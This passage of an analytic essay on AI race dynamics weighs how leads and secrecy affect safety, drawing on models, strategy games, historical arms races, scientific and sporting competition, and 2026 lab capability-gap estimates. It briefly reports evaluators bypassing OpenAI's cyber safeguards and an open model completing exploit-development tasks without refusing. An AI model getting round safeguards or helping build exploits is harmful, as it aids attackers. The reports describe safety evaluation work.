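An example shows why the second factor matters. Suppose the leader is one month ahead, and a risky research method changes a developer's finishing date by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one month. If only the laggard uses it, the laggard wins 16 percent of the time. If the leader uses it too and the outcomes are unrelated, the laggard's chance rises to 24 percent, so the leader does better with the safe method. But if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the laggard's chance falls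 to about 1 percent, because the leader nearly always gains or loses about as much time as the laggard.

A leader can therefore protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble when that gamble would succeed or fail for both. This may apply to AI developers that use similar methods. If the gamble is a dangerous training method, being ahead would not make the leader careful, and the laggard's choice could lead both developers to build risky systems. Participants in Nieken and Sliwka's experiment risked only a worse result, so the experiment can't show whether a leader would still copy the gamble if failure could be disastrous.

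### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary what players know about a rival's capability in a race where they can trade safety for speed. Economists have compared innovation contests with and without a leaderboard, but competitors in those contests choose how much effort to put in and can't endanger each other.

Armstrong and colleagues' model would be fairly easy to turn into an experiment. A computer would randomly assign a capability to each of two participants, who would each choose a safety level after seeing neither capability, only their own, or both. Cash payments would stand in for the model's payoffs.

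The random draw would create leads that don't depend on earlier choices. The model also predicts that secrecy lowers the disaster risk in some settings and raises it in others, which makes for a demanding test. With e at 1 and µ at 4, the risk should be 8 percent with private information and 23 percent with public information. With both e and µ at 0.5, it should be 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information.

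If people behaved as the model predicts, researchers would need about 90 races per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in the first setting. The 2026 experiment was similar in size, with 172 pairs. For the second setting, researchers would need about 250 races per group, or fewer if they compared the safety levels people chose instead of counting disasters.

Researchers could draw on Fudenberg and Koh's models to design a different treatment, in which participants always know who is ahead but learn of a rival's Safe or Unsafe moves immediately, after a few rounds, or never. This would test the effect of detection delay separately from the effect of knowing a rival's capability. Researchers could also let participants slow down together, since monitoring is supposed to help by letting one side respond to the other's restraint.

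### Simulation games with experts

Strategy games simulate a richer situation, often with better-informed players. In "Intelligence Rising", teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, usually one from each country, as they try to develop AI that would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

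Most games had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had between 20 and 60. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and training courses, among other groups. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. On each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose up to two other actions, such as poaching staff or signing a treaty. They commit to these choices before learning what the other teams have chosen, and they can keep their research and actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

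Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several patterns that concern leads and secrecy:

- **Leads often disappeared.** Several teams frequently reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams that had neglected security could lose their advantage late in the game.
- **Runners-up attacked.** In "quite a few" games, the bloc in second place launched an attack to stop the leader. It might learn of the leader's project from published research or from spying.
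- **Openness did not prevent racing.** When all research was public, the technology companies almost always raced.
- **Teams broke agreements in secret.** In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply. Usually at least one would not.

No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risk and argued for safety while playing companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that games often went better when players paused development before reaching that level. Players may find it easier to stop before they are close to building such a system than to hold back a finished one.

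They suspect that secrecy can make a build-up of power more destabilising. Military build-ups in the games seemed to cause less instability than growth in cyber power, possibly because troops and weapons were visible while teams could develop cyber power in secret. They also came to believe that rivals need a guarantee of keeping their autonomy if they lose the race. In terms of the race models, such a guarantee would lower enmity. Both ideas are worth testing, but we can't estimate the size of either effect from the games.

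Much of the evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They completed a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. They discussed their games with each other, so their impressions are not independent. The paper mostly gives frequencies in words such as "often" instead of counts.

The rules and the facilitators also shape the results. A facilitator could announce an independent breakthrough that let other teams catch up, which would help produce the ties in the final turn. The designers deliberately made AI progress fast and set up the game so that companies would race ahead of governments that failed to act. Because a workshop has to end, a team that delays deployment near the end may not get another turn, whereas a real company would still exist after waiting six months.

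To measure the effect of a lead, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times, assign the size of the lead at random and have someone who did not know the assignment record what happened. If runners-up attacked in 30 percent of games with a small lead and 60 percent of games with a large one, researchers would need about 80 games, 40 of each kind, for an 80 percent chance of detecting even a difference this large. That is nearly twice as many games as the facilitators ran in four years.

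## Evidence from weapons programmes, science and sport

Players in experiments and strategy games have little to lose, whereas the stakes in weapons programmes were real. For some of these programmes, we now know both what each side believed about its rival and what was true. Scientists and athletes compete for smaller stakes, but they compete often enough for researchers to measure how rivalry and rank affect the risks they take.

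### The atomic bomb

Scientists in Nazi Germany split uranium in 1938, and physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. This fear spurred the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, according to *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle*, a historical article from the US standards agency NIST.

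By the end of 1942, German leaders had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Americans still feared a German bomb and kept racing to build one first for almost two more years, although Germany had in effect dropped out.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later remark that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

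At least one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb, but the work went on at full speed. This suggests that fear of Germany was not the only reason for haste. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

The most alarming of these risks was that the first test, in July 1945, could set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Edward Teller and some colleagues remained worried until the test was over. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, so the United States could have spent another year on calculations and still finished about three years ahead.

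This counts against the view that a large known lead is enough to make a developer cautious. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader hurries only because of its rivals. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. An AI company that discovered it was far ahead could likewise have other reasons to keep going, such as investors waiting for revenue or patients waiting for new medicines.

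However, the case is better evidence about speed than about safety, because nobody knows which further precautions the scientists would have taken in peacetime, or whether another year of calculations would have reassured Teller.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the Manhattan Project to support their claim that care declines as a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when its bombs would be ready, and by 1944 the project was costing 0.4 percent of GDP.

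These figures show growing confidence and spending, but the evidence of declining care is thin. The paper cites scientists' continued publication of their fission results as a sign that they were not yet sacrificing safety, but publishing helps rivals and is not a safety precaution. The paper also gives no figures for spending on safety. Enmity was rising at the same time as decisiveness, because the United States entered the war in December 1941.

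### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that Soviet leaders hoped the United States would give up the race if it thought it was far behind. The US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building its own missiles as fast as it could.

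By 1961, the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to their 40. By 1965, according to the paper, the United States had produced more than 1,000.

Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the build-up on American ignorance and suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. Their own figures make this doubtful. The false estimate may have started the build-up, but at least 96 percent of the missiles came after the Americans knew they were ahead. Some of these were already on order, and military services and manufacturers had an interest in building the rest.

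In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Within a year, the Soviet Union was secretly moving shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Historians disagree about how much Khrushchev wanted to make up for this weakness and how much he wanted to protect Cuba. If the first motive mattered, the crisis is an example of a country that was behind taking a major risk after its rival publicised its lead.

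Two features of the case could recur in AI. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a large missile programme, gave a higher estimate than the other services. An AI company that warns of a rival's progress while asking for public money or looser rules has a similar interest. Companies also order chips and data centres years ahead, so a race that began with a mistaken estimate could continue after everyone knew the estimate was wrong.

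A missile build-up would make a war more destructive, whereas the race models concern the chance that a hastily built technology fails. A country can build more missiles without engineering them less carefully.

### Sputnik and the space race

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The United States had known about the Soviet satellite programme but had underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch, he pushed ahead with the delayed American project, Vanguard. Its first attempt to launch a satellite failed in December 1957. A different rocket, built by an army team, put a satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958.

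Here a public demonstration made a close rival hurry, as the theory predicts when both sides can see that the gap is small. But the failed launch carried no crew and did little damage beyond embarrassment. The Americans also responded by spending money, and NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. A developer that can speed up by spending more has less need to drop precautions.

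Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other races. They cite the 1986 Challenger disaster as evidence that it still carried risks, but the race to the Moon had ended long before then. Two accidents in 1967 are more relevant. A fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test in January, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in April when his spacecraft crashed on landing. Neither country flew another crew until October 1968.

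Both sides therefore stopped crewed flights for about a year and a half during a close and highly visible race. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not slow a race. But another crash would have mainly hurt the country that launched the flight, by killing its crew and damaging its prestige, so each country had reason to stop whatever its rival did.

### Do the cases fit the theory?

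Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases in a table by how far the laggard was behind a capable leader and whether capabilities were known. For each case, they give the relative level of risk the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low (South Africa's nuclear programme) | High (missile race) |
| **Public information** | High (space race) | Low (Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

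The four cases match the paper's predictions, but the match depends on how it describes them.

South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971. When South Africa refused inspections, the United States grew suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but outsiders did not realise how far the programme had got. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. These were gun-type fission bombs, which work by firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The paper mistakenly calls them thermonuclear weapons, which are much more complex and which the superpowers had possessed since the 1950s.

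The correction matters because South Africa is supposed to be the case with a small gap. With six simple bombs, it was very far behind the United States and the Soviet Union, the two rivals the paper names, and it was not racing either of them to be first. The paper counts the case as low-risk because secrecy kept other countries from joining a race, but that is not evidence of how carefully South Africa built its bombs.

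The missile race and the space race are hard to separate. They involved the same two countries at the same time, and Sputnik's launcher was the rocket Soviet engineers had developed as their first intercontinental missile. The launch publicly proved that the Soviet Union could build such a rocket, but the number it had deployed stayed secret. The table therefore puts one rivalry in opposite cells, depending on whether the reader looks at the ability to build the rocket or the number deployed. It also lists the missile gap as large because the Americans believed they were far behind, though they were ahead by ten to one when they learned the real numbers.

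Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries far behind in nuclear technology accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections and civilian help because they know a race would be futile. They cite Argentina and Brazil as capable countries that chose not to race. But the two were close rivals, both stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s, and both had secretly built uranium enrichment plants. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers and relations improved, they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and neither built a bomb. In this case, openness between close rivals accompanied restraint, whereas the table would lead us to expect a dangerous race.

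Enmity can also be used to adjust the explanations to fit different cases. According to the paper, high enmity led North Korea to seek nuclear weapons even though it was far behind. The paper also describes enmity between South Africa and the superpowers as relatively high, but counts that case as a race avoided.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their four cases illustrations and give no rule for selecting them. If high and low risk were equally common, four cases picked at random would match all four cells one time in 16. A perfect match is very weak evidence when researchers can choose both the cases and how to classify them.

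The table omits the atomic bomb, although the paper discusses it at length. Germany was far behind and did not know how far the Americans had got, so the bomb race belongs in the same cell as the missile race. But Germany took little risk, because it never made a full attempt to build a bomb. If we instead classify the race by American fears of being behind, the United States becomes the laggard and the prediction of high risk fits better.

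Another omitted case is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the paper mentions as an example of secrecy. Soviet biologists said they had put performance ahead of safety partly because the United States might catch up. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. A publicly announced stop had not been enough to end the rival's programme or make it safe. (The paper dates this accident to 1982, and it describes Einstein's 1947 remark about the German bomb as part of a letter to President Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.)

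A fairer test would start with a list of all technology races for which historians have found each side's estimates of the other. One group of researchers would classify the gap between the sides and what each side knew, and another group, unaware of those classifications, would judge how much care each side took. Even then, there might be too few races to separate the effect of a lead from the effects of a war or a change of government.

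### Haste in structural biology

Scientists who race to publish first provide many more cases. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional structure of proteins by firing X-rays at protein crystals. These researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality, including how fine the detail in the X-ray data is and how well the finished model fits data that the researchers had set aside. Hill and Stein combined three such measures into a quality index.

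They analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They estimated how attractive each project would have looked by predicting its citations from facts known before anyone had solved the structure, such as the protein's type and how many papers already discussed it. They expected the most promising projects to attract more competitors, and the threat of losing to make researchers rush.

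To measure actual competition, they counted a project as a race if a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team's became public. About 6 percent of low-potential projects were races.

The next table compares projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The second column subtracts the corresponding difference for structural-genomics groups, which receive public funding to map a wide range of proteins and care less about being first. These groups publish papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other researchers.

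| Effect of high potential | Ordinary researchers | Ordinary researchers relative to structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race | 3.8 points higher | – |
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | About 2.5 months shorter (11%) | Over 4 months shorter (20%) |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

The comparison between groups helps rule out the possibility that important proteins are simply harder to study, since quality would then fall just as much among researchers who are not racing. Controlling for protein size hardly changes the results. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher, the more promising ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

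In a survey experiment, scientists in several fields who read that a hypothetical project was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. This is evidence that competition has a causal effect, though only on what people say they would do.

The direct evidence on races is weaker. Projects that turned out to be races took about five months less than other projects, but their quality was almost the same (a difference of 0.018 standard deviations, well within the margin of error). Hill and Stein argue that a recorded race is a poor measure of the competition a team expected, so they also used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than proteins from other organisms. This method implies that a 3.3-percentage-point rise in the chance of a race shortens projects by about two months and lowers their quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

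Measurement error can't fully explain the difference between the two methods. It should shrink the direct estimates for speed and quality by roughly the same factor, but the speed estimate is 12 times smaller than the second method's, and the quality estimate is nearly 400 times smaller. Human proteins may differ in quality for some other reason, or the teams that end up in races may be unusually good. The comparison with structural-genomics groups is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect.

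These scientists usually can't see how far their rivals have got, so the study can't show how behaviour changes with the size of a lead. It does support the prediction that hidden competitors and attractive prizes lead to hastier work. AI developers have similar difficulty judging their rivals' progress when those rivals keep their best models internal.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that structural biology teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. If a threat this modest can make people cut quality checks, a race for a much larger prize could create stronger pressure to do so.

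But poor work in this field is fairly easy to fix. Replicating a typical structure costs about $120,000, and later teams recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The same pattern may hold for ordinary faults in AI products, which a company can fix after release. Researchers might be much more careful if a mistake could cause an irreversible disaster, so the size of the effect does not transfer to that case.

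### How weightlifters respond to their rank

In weightlifting, unlike in structural biology, everyone can see who is ahead. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations of 3,763 competitors at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

Each weightlifter has three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the final score is the sum of the best successful lift of each type. Before every attempt, the athlete announces a weight. A heavier weight brings a higher score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely. Researchers can therefore see from the announcement how much risk the athlete meant to take, whereas in most earlier studies of tournaments they had to infer risk from how much results varied.

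Athletes took the least risk when in first place. Risk-taking increased from first place to sixth and then fell, returning to the leader's level between 11th and 17th place, depending on the method. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would have in first. This extra weight is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next and lowers the chance of success by about two percentage points.

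The weight athletes announced depended on their distance from rivals as well as their rank. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those with a close rival ahead and a distant one behind announced 1.2 kg more, while those in the reverse position announced 1.2 kg less. Athletes also took more risk when many competitors had similar scores.

This agrees with the dynamic models in which a laggard gambles if it has a fair chance of catching up and holds back if it doesn't. A second-placed AI developer with a comfortable margin over the third might be especially willing to gamble, because it could catch the leader and is unlikely to be overtaken. The leader's caution also fits models in which a visible lead makes the developer in front more careful.

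However, an athlete in sixth place was at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed in lifting a given weight than the same athlete in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the likely cause is psychological pressure, and they found that success rates were also lower at the most prestigious competitions. This kind of pressure may not affect a company that makes decisions over months.

*Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two Stage Tournaments* examined professional teams in a natural experiment in which one side started with an advantage. It found no support for any of the usual theory's predictions, which are that leaders try harder or sabotage their rivals, and that laggards take more risk in the final stage. The weightlifters' behaviour may therefore not be typical even of sport.

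A failed lift also harms only the athlete, who uses up an attempt. If a disaster in an AI race would harm everyone, the weightlifters' willingness to gamble is a better guide to the behaviour of a laggard with high enmity than to that of one with low enmity, which would have more to lose from the disaster.

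## AI developers today: measured gaps and decisions that depend on them

AI developers have to estimate their rank from tests, usually of the models their rivals have chosen to release. Several organisations published such estimates in 2026, and the estimates agree more on who is ahead than on the size of the lead.

### The gaps between the leading American companies

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its analysis, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, first place has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has kept it for about seven weeks.

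A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because companies sometimes break their own records. Epoch AI lists the reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) that set records on the index. The first was OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, followed by OpenAI's o1 in December. The first from another company was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led this group for more than six months, although neither of its models held the record for much more than three.

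In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google was roughly 2.3 months behind OpenAI, and Anthropic roughly 2.7. But the uncertainty range for each score spans more than ten points, so even their order is unclear.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if dropping every precaution saved six months, a lead of 2.3 months would be a Δ of 0.39. With an enmity of 0.9 and public capabilities, the leader would then choose a safety level of only 0.43. Nobody has measured how much time a real company would save, so this shows only that a lead of two or three months could be too small to keep the leader safe.

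The companies' rankings were still changing in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

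### How far behind are Chinese models?

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them, while most leading American models are closed. Estimates of the gap between open and closed models are therefore a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed one on each day from January to late May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), after an earlier test of a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer comparison of cyber skills.

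| Published in 2026 | Evaluator | Model tested | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open model each day | General | 4 on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

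It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its 2026 result is an improvement for open models. But the gap Epoch AI measures in general capabilities grew slightly from its three-month average for 2023 to 2025.

The developers claim smaller gaps than CAISI has found. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), while CAISI put it eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both released within the previous few months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and never published.

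### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the spread comes from how one tests whether an open model has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average gap is four months by this test, and six months if the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. All three figures cover the same models over the same five months.

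The measured gap also depends on when the models are compared. AISI counts the months between the release of an open model and the release of the closed model it matches. Epoch AI's average also includes the days after an open model's release, when closed models may improve while the best open model stays the same. If a trailing developer released a model every four months, and each was four months behind on its first day, the gap would be four months by AISI's method and about six by Epoch AI's.

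The gap between two models can be large on one benchmark and almost zero on another. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's unpublished software test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. Good models all score near the maximum on the easier tests, so those tests can't show who is ahead. Developers may also train their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private ones.

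Press reports can turn one favourable ranking into a claim about the whole race. In July 2026, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the best American models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. The Decoder reported soon afterwards that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin at developing cyber exploits. CAISI's estimate of the model's cyber ability was preliminary and rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

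A sudden jump by the leader immediately widens the gap in points but not the gap in months. Suppose a laggard matches a six-month-old model, and the leader then releases one that is 10 points better. The laggard is now 10 points further behind but still six months behind, and the gap in months will grow over time if it can't repeat the jump. AISI gives a similar caution about its finding that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber skills of models from before April 2026. In that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI has seen, so the finding doesn't show how soon open models will match those gains.

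**Computing power** used in training does not by itself determine which developer leads. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5 despite using an estimated 86 times as much computation. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but the differences are large enough that the conclusion still holds.

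A developer's total stock of chips may still be a better guide to its future than its latest model. Besides training models, developers need chips to run experiments, serve customers and, increasingly, run AI agents that do their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. A rival that could train an equally good model but run only a tenth as many agents would probably fall behind later.

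### Can rivals see each other's best models?

A company can test a rival's released model within hours, but it cannot test the model its rival is using internally. Fudenberg and Koh cite the evaluation organisation METR for this difference between public and internal capabilities, and Pistillo and colleagues report that companies regard their internal agents as the real frontier. Even an announced model may be unavailable to rivals. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, apart from some access through a security product.

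At 14 points of progress a year, a company that keeps its best model internal for three months hides about 3.5 points, more than the 2.7-point gap between OpenAI's and Google's released models in May. Public scores can therefore show that the leading companies are close, but not which one is ahead.

Hidden models can also make each company think it is the leader. Suppose two companies are level, and each has an internal model three months ahead of its released one. If each compares its internal model with the other's released one, both will believe they have a three-month lead. A careful company would allow for its rival's hidden progress, but it would have to guess the amount. If it guessed six months, it would think it was three months behind.

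American AI companies probably know more about a lagging Chinese developer than it knows about them. American companies and agencies can download an open Chinese model, run it on their own machines and examine it without limits. CAISI also has a mandate under the White House's AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models. Chinese developers can use only the public versions of closed American models, which may have extra safeguards. The American advantage is limited because Chinese companies can have unreleased models too, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed.

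**Leaks and imitation** reveal more. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026), describes several routes. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

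Rivals can sometimes learn from a release that an idea works without learning how. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but rivals then knew that the approach could succeed. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. OpenAI's release was like the news of a breakthrough in Bimpikis and colleagues' contest.

Disclosure rules fill few of the gaps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They note that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies only sporadically report how much research they have handed to AI agents, and that each reports it in its own way. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and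 development, while OpenAI says its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Because the two companies use different measures, readers cannot tell from these figures which has automated more.

In November 2026, OpenAI offered more comparable evidence. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that the company published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace development. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

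If every company regularly published its pretraining perplexity, each could see whether the others were slowing down. But perplexity depends on the test text, so the companies would need a common one. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, and pretraining perplexity would not capture those improvements. The figures would also show who was ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that this knowledge could make a close race more dangerous.

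The race between American companies is probably closest to private information with delayed and partial disclosure, though the industry doesn't fit neatly into any of the three information cases. Developers know a good deal about their own models, so the no-information case doesn't apply, although they can misjudge how dangerous those models are. Capabilities are nearly public once released, but those still inside a company are mostly private, and they matter most for who will release the next leading model.

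### Company rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, ties pausing development to whether the company has a significant lead.

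Anthropic's rule resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model that a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. The rule's effect depends on how large a lead counts as significant. If the threshold were six months, very few companies would clearly have met it since GPT-4. If it were one month, a company might meet it after releasing a model and no longer meet it after a rival's next release. Anthropic also has to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' internal models.

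OpenAI's rule depends on how a rival behaves, so even a developer far behind could trigger it. OpenAI would have to decide whether a model several months behind the frontier was dangerous enough to count, and CAISI's tests suggest that this might be hard. In those tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its safeguards.

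A reasonable argument for such a rule is that safeguarding an ability in one model achieves less if a rival's unprotected model already offers it to criminals. But this doesn't justify relaxing safeguards on a new ability that only the leader's model has. Two companies with OpenAI's rule also wouldn't give each other a reason to relax if both kept strong safeguards, though a third company with none could give both of them one.

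### What developers did in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and withheld it from the public. Partners in a programme called Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix bugs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later the same month. Transformer, reporting AISI's tests, described GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos, though slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack.

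Anthropic kept its model away from attackers, but a rival offered a similar ability to the public within weeks. This is close to a direct test of what one leader can achieve by holding back. OpenAI relied on safeguards instead. AISI's experts took six hours to find a way around them that worked on every harmful cyber request they tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version.

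The head start may still have helped defenders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Organisations have usually fixed, or are fixing, the vulnerabilities they disclose. Other models may have found some of these, so the whole increase can't be attributed to Anthropic's restraint. But the timing fits the idea that even a few months' lead can make useful safety work possible if the leader gives defenders access first.

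Several American companies slowed releases over security risks in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) contrasts them with Chinese companies that were pressing ahead, but also reports that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled settings. A company that is behind may therefore also restrict access when its own model becomes dangerous enough.

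In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on developers to slow capability research so that safety work and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

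Amodei and the signatories make different assumptions about leads. If China is as far behind as Amodei estimates, American companies could slow down together for a while without losing first place. The letter's emphasis on international tools suggests a longer slowdown, which would require a way to confirm that foreign developers were slowing down too. A company that fears it is behind could support either proposal out of self-interest, since a general slowdown would give it time to catch up.

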